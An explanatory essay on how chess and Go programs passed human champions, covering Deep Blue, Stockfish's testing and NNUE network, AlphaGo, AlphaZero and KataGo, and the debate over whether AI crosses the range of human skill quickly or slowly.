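| May 1997 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Kasparov – Deep Junior | 3–3 |
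| November 2003 | Kasparov – X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams – Hydra | ½–5½ |
| November–December 2006 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

In 2002 Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, could still beat a program by conventional means. He won two early games by playing quietly for advantages that would matter only after more moves than the program could search. He then lost one game through a blunder and another after a risky sacrifice.

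Adams, ranked seventh in the world, drew one game and lost five against Hydra, a cluster of computers with special chess hardware. In 2006, Kramnik played Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary computer with two processors and searched about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Kramnik drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. Nobody has staged a comparable match on even terms since.

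Computer ratings passed human ones at about the same time. AI Impacts dates this to 2006, when a Swedish rating list rated the program Rybka at 2902, above Kasparov's record of 2851. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so the exact year is uncertain, but 2006 fits the match results.

### A ten-thousandth of the speed

In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone. According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, a post by the programmer Jeff Atwood, it searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second and achieved a performance rating of 2898. (A performance rating is the rating that would match a player's results in one event.)

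| Year | Machine | Positions per second | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Mac Hack VI | 10 | 1529 |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 | under 1,500 | 1722 |
| 1983 | Belle | about 160,000 | 2250 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 200 million | beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | 8 million | beat Kramnik 4–2 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | under 20,000 | 2898 in one event |

Up to 1997, stronger machines were also faster ones. After that, programs needed to search far fewer positions, so better software must have made up the difference. The phone was at least 10,000 times slower than Deep Blue. Belle may be the better comparison, since it was about eight times faster than the phone but played hundreds of rating points worse.

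The phone's rating should be read with some caution. It won nine games and drew one, which implies a lead of about 470 points by FIDE's table, so its opponents averaged around 2430, below the 2500 that a grandmaster normally needs. The tournament shows that a phone could easily beat strong masters, but it doesn't show that the phone could have beaten Kasparov. Programs also differ in how much work they do on each position, so the ratio of 10,000 is only a rough measure of the gain from software.

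Better-documented evidence came in January 2020, when the Stockfish developers estimated that their engine, on a four-core processor, would be level with the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion took three minutes a move, the engine would take less than a fifth of a second.

Hardware kept improving too. On the fastest machines, Stockfish now searches over 500 million positions a second, more than Deep Blue did with its special chips.

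### What people expected

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years. In 1967 the best-known program played like an average tournament amateur.

In 1968, David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, after beating the strongest program at the time 3½–1½, and he beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989.

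Other chess players underestimated computers. Edward Lasker, another international master, had maintained that computers could not play like a master, but he took it back in 1978 after a computer beat him. At a press conference in early 1988, Kasparov ruled out a computer beating a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that November. But the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, who worked on chess programs, overestimated them. In 1989 he predicted a 6–6 tie between twelve programs and twelve Dutch masters, and the masters won 8½–3½.

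The forecast by Simon, the AI researcher, was much too early, and most of the players' forecasts were too late. These are only a handful of forecasts, though, and people tend to remember the ones that failed badly. Hsu did well in 1999 when he suggested that a desktop computer, or even a laptop, might soon beat the champion, but he expected it to need a new chess chip, and Deep Fritz beat the champion without one.

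Some people also underestimated how much programs would improve after they had won. In 2006 Atwood wrote that faster hardware and better algorithms were unlikely to bring further meaningful gains in chess. Ten years later he called this "totally completely wrong". The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020.

### Testing every change

Much of the later progress came from improvements that were each too small to notice by watching games. In 2013 the Stockfish project started using Fishtest, a system that developer Gary Linscott set up to measure such changes. Anyone can let their computer play test games for Fishtest, according to Stockfish's *Get Involved*.

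A developer submits a modified version of the engine, and volunteers' computers play it against the current version and send in the results. The server compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds no strength and that it adds two Elo points. It calculates how many times more likely the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. According to a forum thread, *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*, the change passes if the logarithm rises above 2.94 and fails if it falls below −2.94, and the games continue while it is in between. These limits keep the chances of wrongly passing a change and of wrongly failing one at about 5% each, since 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

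A change to Stockfish that passes in fast games must pass again in longer ones. *Stockfish*, a forum's copy of the project's notes, records an adjustment from May 2025 that needed 31,648 games in the first stage and 177,720 in the second. In the second stage, the adjusted program won 45,524 games, lost 44,920 and drew the rest, a gain of 1.18 Elo points.

Fishtest plays each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game, so neither version benefits from a better starting position. It counts the results in pairs, which gives the same certainty from fewer games, according to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*. Fishtest still needs a great deal of computing power. In 2019 one volunteer, Bojun Guo, connected a whole data centre, and at its peak Fishtest ran 25,600 games a minute on 17,466 processor cores.

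### A small neural network

Until 2020 Stockfish evaluated positions with formulas that people had written for things like king safety and tuned with the help of Fishtest. That August the developers added an alternative, NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network", which programmers had first used in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network is a large formula whose numbers come from training on examples. This one was trained on millions of positions to predict the score that a moderately deep search had given each of them.

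Programs that use NNUE still use alpha-beta search. A neural network normally takes much longer to calculate than a handwritten formula, which would leave less time for that search. NNUE avoids most of the extra calculation because a typical move changes only one or two pieces. The program keeps the first and largest stage of the calculation from the previous position and updates only the parts that the move affects.

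Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported that the new version of Stockfish searched only half as many positions per second. It was still stronger, because its more accurate estimates more than made up for the lost speed. In the 60,000-game test that Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes, the new version won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points.

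Stockfish 12, the first release with the NNUE neural network, came out in September 2020. It was 130 Elo points stronger than the previous release, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. A test quoted in *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* (2020) measured the gain at 130.37 points over 49,862 games. By August 2023 the handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, and the developers deleted the handwritten code.

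The networks have improved largely through better training data. Since 2021 much of it has come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. For the latest release, the developers had a strong Leela network score hundreds of billions of training positions.

### Stockfish's gains by release

For each major release, the developers publish the engine's gain over an earlier version.

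| Release | Date | Reported gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 6 | January 2015 | 50 over Stockfish 5 |
| Stockfish 7 | January 2016 | about 60 over Stockfish 6 |
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 50 over Stockfish 10 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | about 130 over Stockfish 11 |
| Stockfish 14 | July 2021 | at least 400 over Stockfish 7 |
| Stockfish 15 | April 2022 | 36 over Stockfish 14 |
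| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 over Stockfish 15 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | up to 27 over Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 over Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | up to 20 over Stockfish 17 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 over Stockfish 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 over Stockfish 18 |

The figures come from long matches between versions, separate from the tests of single changes. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, these matches had 40,000 games in 2020, and each player had one minute plus 0.6 seconds a move on a single core. "Up to" appears to mean the best result among several conditions. For example, two months before Stockfish 18 came out, a poster in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) reported that a development version led Stockfish 17 by 44.76 points in one test and 40.45 in another.

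The choice of openings also affects the Elo numbers. Top engines now draw nearly every game from a balanced opening, so Stockfish's developers start games from positions where one side already has a clear advantage. This produces more wins and losses, and so larger Elo gaps. The developers consider it almost impossible to place Stockfish on the human rating scale, because there are too few games in which people win or draw against it.

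The reported gains have become smaller. Stockfish improved by about 80 points a year from version 7 to version 14. The main releases since then add up to at most 222 points in a little over five years, or about 43 a year. Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates the versions separately, shows even smaller gains. Between Stockfish 14 and 18, its ratings rose by 144 points in fast games and 71 in longer ones, while the developers' figures add up to 178. Frequent draws account for at least part of the smaller gains, because they hide differences in strength.

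Draws don't distort comparisons of analysis time in the same way. The developers reported in 2024 that Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 with roughly the same quality. The two releases were 38 months apart, so better software halved the time needed for a given quality of analysis about every 15 months.

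## How did Go programs pass the professionals so quickly?

Each rapid rise in the strength of Go programs followed a new method. The programs spent almost four decades as weak amateurs, then climbed to strong amateur level in about five years. Fifteen months after a program first beat a professional on even terms, a successor won every game against the best players in the world.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateurs start with *kyu* ranks, which count down from about 30 to 1 as they improve, and then earn *dan* ranks, which count up from 1. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9.

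### Why chess methods failed

A perfectly ordered alpha-beta search has to score about 7.8 billion positions to look eight half-moves ahead in Go, compared with 3 million in chess. The Go search would take 39 seconds at Deep Blue's speed, and eight half-moves is not far to look ahead in a game where an early stone can affect the result hundreds of moves later.

Evaluation was a bigger problem, according to *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014). A chess program can usefully estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and their worth depends on which groups will survive. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012), a review, reports that the best known evaluation formulas judged positions no better than a beginner.

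The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). There is little early evidence because programs rarely entered tournaments. By the mid-2000s, the strongest programs had reached only 6 kyu on the KGS server.

### Judging a position with random games

In 2006 programmers found a way to do without an evaluation function. *Monte Carlo tree search* rates a position by finishing the game from there many times with random moves and counting the wins. This works because a finished game of Go is easy to score. If a program wins 73% of its random games after move A and 54% after move B, it rates A higher.

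Random moves are bad, but both sides make them. A position from which a player wins most random games also tends to be easy to win against a real opponent, who makes mistakes too.

The program doesn't divide its random games evenly between the moves. It keeps a tree of the moves it has tried, with the number of games and wins for each, and repeats four steps:

1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree.
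2. Finish the game from there with random moves, which is called a *playout*.
3. Add the result to the record of every move along the path.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

A move is promising if it has won often, but the program also gives a bonus to moves it has tried only a few times, since they may be better than they look. The tree therefore grows deepest along the best moves. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest winning percentage. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is more reliable than 7 wins in 10.

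Programmers soon improved on purely random playouts by making the program favour obvious moves, such as saving stones from immediate capture. By 2011 the program Zen had reached 5 dan on KGS, ten ranks above the best programs of the mid-2000s. Programs also began to beat professionals who gave them handicap stones. The results up to 2010 come from Gelly and colleagues, and the later ones from Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

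| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan (8 dan) | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori (4 dan) | 8, then 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun (9 dan) | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori (4 dan) | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki (9 dan) | 5, then 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio (9 dan) | 4 |

These were single games, and Takemiya and Ishida were former champions in their sixties. Without a handicap, the programs were still weaker than the best amateurs. In 2014 Crazy Stone won the first game of a best-of-five match against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, but lost the match.

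### What experts expected

David Levy, who won his chess bet in 1978, had also correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he wrote that reaching world-champion level would take "until 2035 or thereabouts". Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on Go programs, noted in July 2014 that progress had slowed. They thought programs would "eventually" match the best players but gave no date. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the following year, a feat that Silver and colleagues described as "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

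Hsu (2007), who designed Deep Blue's chip, was more optimistic. In *Cracking Go*, he predicted a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He was right about the date, but he wrongly expected the machine to rely on brute-force search like Deep Blue's.

The handicap games would also have given a good forecast, though partly by luck. The handicap fell from nine stones in 2008 to four in 2012, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero in about 2015. But the handicap was still four stones in 2013, and the program that finally won on even terms used a method that no earlier program had used.

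### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. One suggested moves, so the search could concentrate on fewer of them. The other evaluated positions, so the search no longer depended on playouts alone.

The *policy network* gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the move the player had made. This took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, graphics chips that also run neural networks well. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

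DeepMind then had a copy of this network play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The new network won over 80% of its games against the original. Even without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could do well in training by recognising the game. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on only one position from each. After that, its error was almost as low on new positions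 (0.234) as on those it had seen (0.226).

During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations before each move. At every step down the tree it picks the move with the highest score:

score = average result + c × P × √(total trials) / (1 + trials of this move)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose AlphaGo has run 100 simulations on three candidate moves, with c equal to 1 and results scored from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

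| Move | P | Trials | Average result | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 35 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The next simulation tries B. When it reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the new position in two ways and averages the scores. If the value network gives 0.60 and a fast playout ends in a win, which counts as 1, the result is 0.80, and B's average rises from 0.55 to about 0.56.

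When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. If it stopped now, it would play A, the policy network's favourite, even though B has done better so far. If the averages stayed about the same, B would overtake A in number of trials within about 50 more simulations. The search can therefore override the policy network's preference, but only after enough simulations favour another move.

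DeepMind tested how much each part of AlphaGo contributed to its strength. On a single machine, the full program was rated 2,890. Removing the value network lowered its rating to 2,416, and removing the playouts instead lowered it to 2,177. Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, was rated 1,929. Spreading AlphaGo over many machines, with 176 GPUs instead of 8, added only 250 points. Most of its lead over earlier programs therefore came from the new method, although running the networks at all took far more computing power than the older programs used.

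The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose a wider variety of good moves, which gives the search more to explore.

### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

Besides their formal match in October 2015, AlphaGo and Fan Hui played five faster informal games, and Fan won two of them.

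Opinions differed on whether AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol five months later. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to a "child prodigy" without experience and expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. AlphaGo's games against Fan, in which experts had found mistakes, were a poor guide to how it would play against Lee. By DeepMind's ratings it had gained about 600 points since then, so the version Lee faced would have beaten the October version about 97% of the time.

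AlphaGo won four of the five games in Seoul, losing only the fourth. More than 200 million people watched, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

AlphaGo Master appeared on two Asian Go servers at the end of December 2016, under the names Magist and Master. It played 60 fast games in a week, including three against Ke Jie and five against the Korean champion Park Junghwan. The game records in *AlphaGo*, an online archive, show that 45 of its opponents resigned and two lost by half a point. In May 2017 it beat Ke 3–0 in slower games. That week it also beat a team of five leading Chinese professionals who chose their moves together.

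| Version | Date | Hardware during play | Rating | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 – May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 online, 3–0 against Ke Jie |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 (published) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee (three-day version), 89–11 against Master |

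TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

Between October 2015 and early January 2017, AlphaGo's rating rose by 1,714 points, or about 114 a month. Nine years of work on Monte Carlo tree search had produced a smaller gain. The 2015 version of Crazy Stone was rated about 1,500 points above GNU Go, a program that used the older methods and has a rating of 431 on the same scale. These ratings are approximate, but AlphaGo's improvement was clearly large.

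The largest jump was the 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and Master, and better network design probably explains much of it. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same games. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Master used both changes. Together the gains slightly exceed the whole jump, but DeepMind measured them with AlphaGo Zero's search and training data, so they may not apply exactly to Master.

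### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned without human games. Its input was just the positions of the stones and the recent moves, while earlier versions also received hand-made features, such as whether a move would capture a group. It used one network instead of separate policy and value networks, and evaluated new positions with that network alone, without playouts.

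DeepMind still gave it the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original.

Without human games to imitate, the network learned from moves found by search. A search that starts from the network's suggestions finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search results, so the next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves.

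AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. In the example above, if the averages stayed at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40, a search of that length would end with about 400 trials of A, 1,175 of B and 25 of C. Dividing by 1,600 gives the target for each move:

| Move | Network's first impression | Target from search |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 73% |
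| C | 10% | 2% |

The position also gets a second target, the winner of the game. Training reduces the sum

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, p is the network's probability for each move and π is the target from search. There is also a small penalty that discourages memorising. In the example the second part starts at 1.05 and can fall no lower than 0.64, the value when the network's probabilities match the search. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first part is 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44.

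The search can't judge every position correctly, but the result of each game comes from the rules, not the network. If the network overrates a kind of position, the program will lose games from those positions, and training will lower the network's estimate of them. Some randomness in the choice of moves also leads the program to try moves it would otherwise not try.

Each version played 25,000 games against itself to produce training data. A newly trained version replaced the current best version only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

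### AlphaGo Zero's training, day by day

The three-day run had these stages:

- **3 hours:** it tried to capture as many stones as possible, like a human beginner.
- **19 hours:** it understood the basics of territory, influence and which groups would survive.
- **24 hours:** by this point it had overtaken a network of the same design that DeepMind trained on human games.
- **36 hours:** it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months.
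- **72 hours:** it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, even after AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about *ladders*, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

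DeepMind's longer run used a network twice as deep. It reached Master's level after about three weeks and finished after 40 days and 29 million games.

These times are short partly because the games ran in parallel. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in the first three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, playing them one after another would take more than 12 years, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 at once.

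### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi. The new program, AlphaZero, received the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours of training and Elmo, the leading shogi program, after less than two.

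In 100 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which implies a lead of about 100 Elo points. In shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, which implies a lead of about 400. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, although unlike AlphaGo Zero it did not use the board's symmetry.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computing power, because its network needed far more calculation for each position. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish was an old version and had to play at a fixed minute per move, which kept it from saving time for difficult positions. DeepMind later arranged a match of 1,000 games with normal time controls. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Stockfish gained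 more than that from its own neural network in 2020.

AlphaZero's lead in chess was therefore real but small, and it didn't last. The method's generality was more unusual. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that earlier strong programs were each built for one game, and that AlphaZero was the first to be both general and strong.

### KataGo and the cost of training

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, but it published the method, and others copied it. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years (equivalent to one GPU running for 74 years). AlphaZero's main run for Go used about 41 TPU-years.

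David Wu's KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. It then played three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo and won between 60% and 64% of the games in each.

Wu found out where the savings came from by leaving out one technique at a time in shorter runs of about two days.

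| Technique | Extra training time needed without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 65% |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 60% |
| Go-specific inputs, such as which stones a ladder can capture | 55% |
| Searching deeply on only some of the moves | 37% |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 30% |
| Testing more unusual moves, but leaving the bad ones out of the training target | 25% |

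The first technique helps because the result of a game contains very little information. A program that learns only that it lost can't tell which part of the board it misjudged. If it also predicts who will own each point, its largest errors will be in the area where it went wrong.

A Go program needs long searches to find good moves to learn from, but it also needs many finished games to learn to predict the winner. At first, KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and played the others quickly, which gave it plenty of both.

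Multiplying the speedups from the six techniques makes training about nine times as fast, which leaves much of the fiftyfold saving unexplained. Wu thinks nine is an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Differences in software and hardware probably explain some of the rest. The Go-specific inputs make KataGo less general than AlphaZero, though both started from random play and used no human games.

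KataGo continued to train after its first release, and by 2022 its newer networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The researchers attacked KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and they found weaknesses that even this much training had not removed.

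## Did machines cross the range of human skill quickly or slowly?

Go programs took 47 years to beat a professional on even terms, and only another 15 months to beat all the best players. Histories like this led some writers on the future of AI to expect machines to go from an ordinary person's level to a genius's almost overnight, and others to expect the same step to take decades.

### The case for a fast crossing

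In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the low end, and the two people almost at the same point. This scale is much longer than the everyday one, which seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky argued that both people have the same brain structures, so Einstein's advantage probably comes from minor genetic differences. The gap in brain design between either of them and a chimpanzee is far larger.

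The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same view, writing in *Superintelligence* (excerpted on organism.earth) that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds".

These claims about distance become a forecast only if the work of building a mind grows with the distance along Yudkowsky's line. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, spelled out that forecast in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Under that forecast, if machines reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, they might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

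Alexander once found this convincing and used Go to support it. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it an 11-stone handicap. Less than twenty years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, though six months before that match no program had beaten a professional in an even game.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and likely future of AI, looked at the same kind of evidence over a longer period in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She found that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level past Kasparov, beating steadily better players along the way. Progress in Go and poker looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest cases of a fast crossing were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

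Grace also criticized the argument from similar brains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagined a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Someone building a car from scratch can't expect the same jump in speed on reaching two miles an hour, because the broken car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one.

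People may differ in a similar way. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, there will always be a wide range of ability, however easy or hard it is to design better minds, because new mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes old ones. Grace's extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than a dead brain long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

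Grace's argument shows that similar brains need not mean fast progress, but it gives no reason to expect slow progress. For that, she relied on the histories, and she acknowledged that general AI might not follow them. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while she roughly estimated that a person would gain 300 from a doubling in brain size. She assumed that brain sizes have a standard deviation of about 10%, which makes a doubling about seven standard deviations. She also assumed a correlation of about a third between brain size and intelligence, so a doubling would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations, which she took to be worth 300 points at chess. Grace called each of the correlations problematic, and a doubling is far outside the normal range of brain sizes.

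AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds some evidence that people differ a lot. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, though their bodies have nearly the same design. But training could explain much of these differences, and a machine may not have to repeat a person's training.

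### Dating the crossing

In 2020 AI Impacts tried to date the milestones in several of these histories. For each task, its researchers looked for the first attempt, the first program to match a human beginner and the first to match the best people.

| Task | From first attempt to beginner | Crossing the human range | Length of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 1957–2006 | about 49 years |
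| Go | up to 19 years | before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 years |
| English draughts | 4 to 10 years | about 1956–61 to 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | 1998–2018, to high professional level | about 20 years |
| Image classification | over 14 years | 2012–15, from untrained to trained people | 3 years |

The starting dates are the weakest part of these estimates. For chess, AI Impacts chose the unsourced rating of 800 for 1957 over a second unsourced graph, which shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. That is hard to believe because no complete chess program existed yet. The end date is also debatable, and using Deep Blue's win in 1997 gives 40 years instead of 49.

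For Go, Grace relied on informed guesses by people such as David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Programs might have reached beginner level at any time after the first one appeared in 1968, so they took between 30 and 49 years to cross the range of human skill.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes its dates mostly from Wikipedia, whose accounts disagreed in places. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television in 1956. Part of the evidence that it played at least as well as a beginner is that IBM's share price reportedly rose by 15 points when shareholders saw it. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called a former Connecticut champion, though he didn't win that title until 1966. The end date is also questionable, because the program Chinook took the championship in 1994 without ever winning a match against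 the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with cancer after six drawn games.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the starting date on private conversations with people who write programs that play StarCraft. They thought it had been possible to write one that could beat a new player ever since the game came out in 1998. His period also covers two games, because the professional whom DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat in 2018 was playing the sequel, StarCraft II. Korzekwa calls the end point superhuman in his table but claims only a "broadly high professional level" in his text. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, since AlphaStar's opponent had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit.

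The three-year figure for images depends on a narrow range of human scores. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, out of 1,000 categories. Five untrained people took the test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The benchmark for trained people was the better of two annotators from an earlier study, who had practised on a few hundred images and got 94.9% right. A program called AlexNet beat the untrained median in 2012 with 84.7%, and another program beat the trained annotator in 2015 with about 95.5%.

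A few hundred practice images is very little training compared with a chess master's years of study. Nobody knows how well a person could classify photographs after ten years of practice, because nobody has had a reason to try. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent review, treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance and sets the threshold for superhuman performance at half that rate. By that standard, programs became superhuman in 2017, four years after they reached beginner level.

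The dates could easily be wrong by several years, and in Go by almost two decades, but no plausible correction would mean that machines crossed the range of human skill quickly in the board games.

If distance on Yudkowsky's line also measured the work involved, machines should have taken a long time to reach the level of the weakest people and then a short time to pass the best. Image classification followed that pattern. Chess programs did the reverse, reaching beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all. But chess isn't quite a fair test. As Alexander pointed out, mice can't play it, and the worst human players may be close to as bad as it is possible to be, which would leave machines little room for improvement before reaching beginner level.

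### How both sides can be right about chess

The highest rating any person has achieved is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. From a beginner's 800, that is 2,082 points. Spread evenly over 49 years, it comes to about 42.5 points a year, which gives these times to the top:

| Starting level | Points below 2,882 | Years at an even pace |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (800) | 2,082 | 49 |
| Average player (1500) | 1,382 | 33 |
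| Lowest professional level used by AI Impacts (2200) | 682 | 16 |
| Typical grandmaster (2500) | 382 | 9 |

Programs took half a century to progress from beginner to champion level, which looks slow. The same rate of progress looks fast to someone who starts paying attention when programs begin to trouble grandmasters, because that person misses the first four-fifths of the progress and sees programs overtake everyone within a decade.

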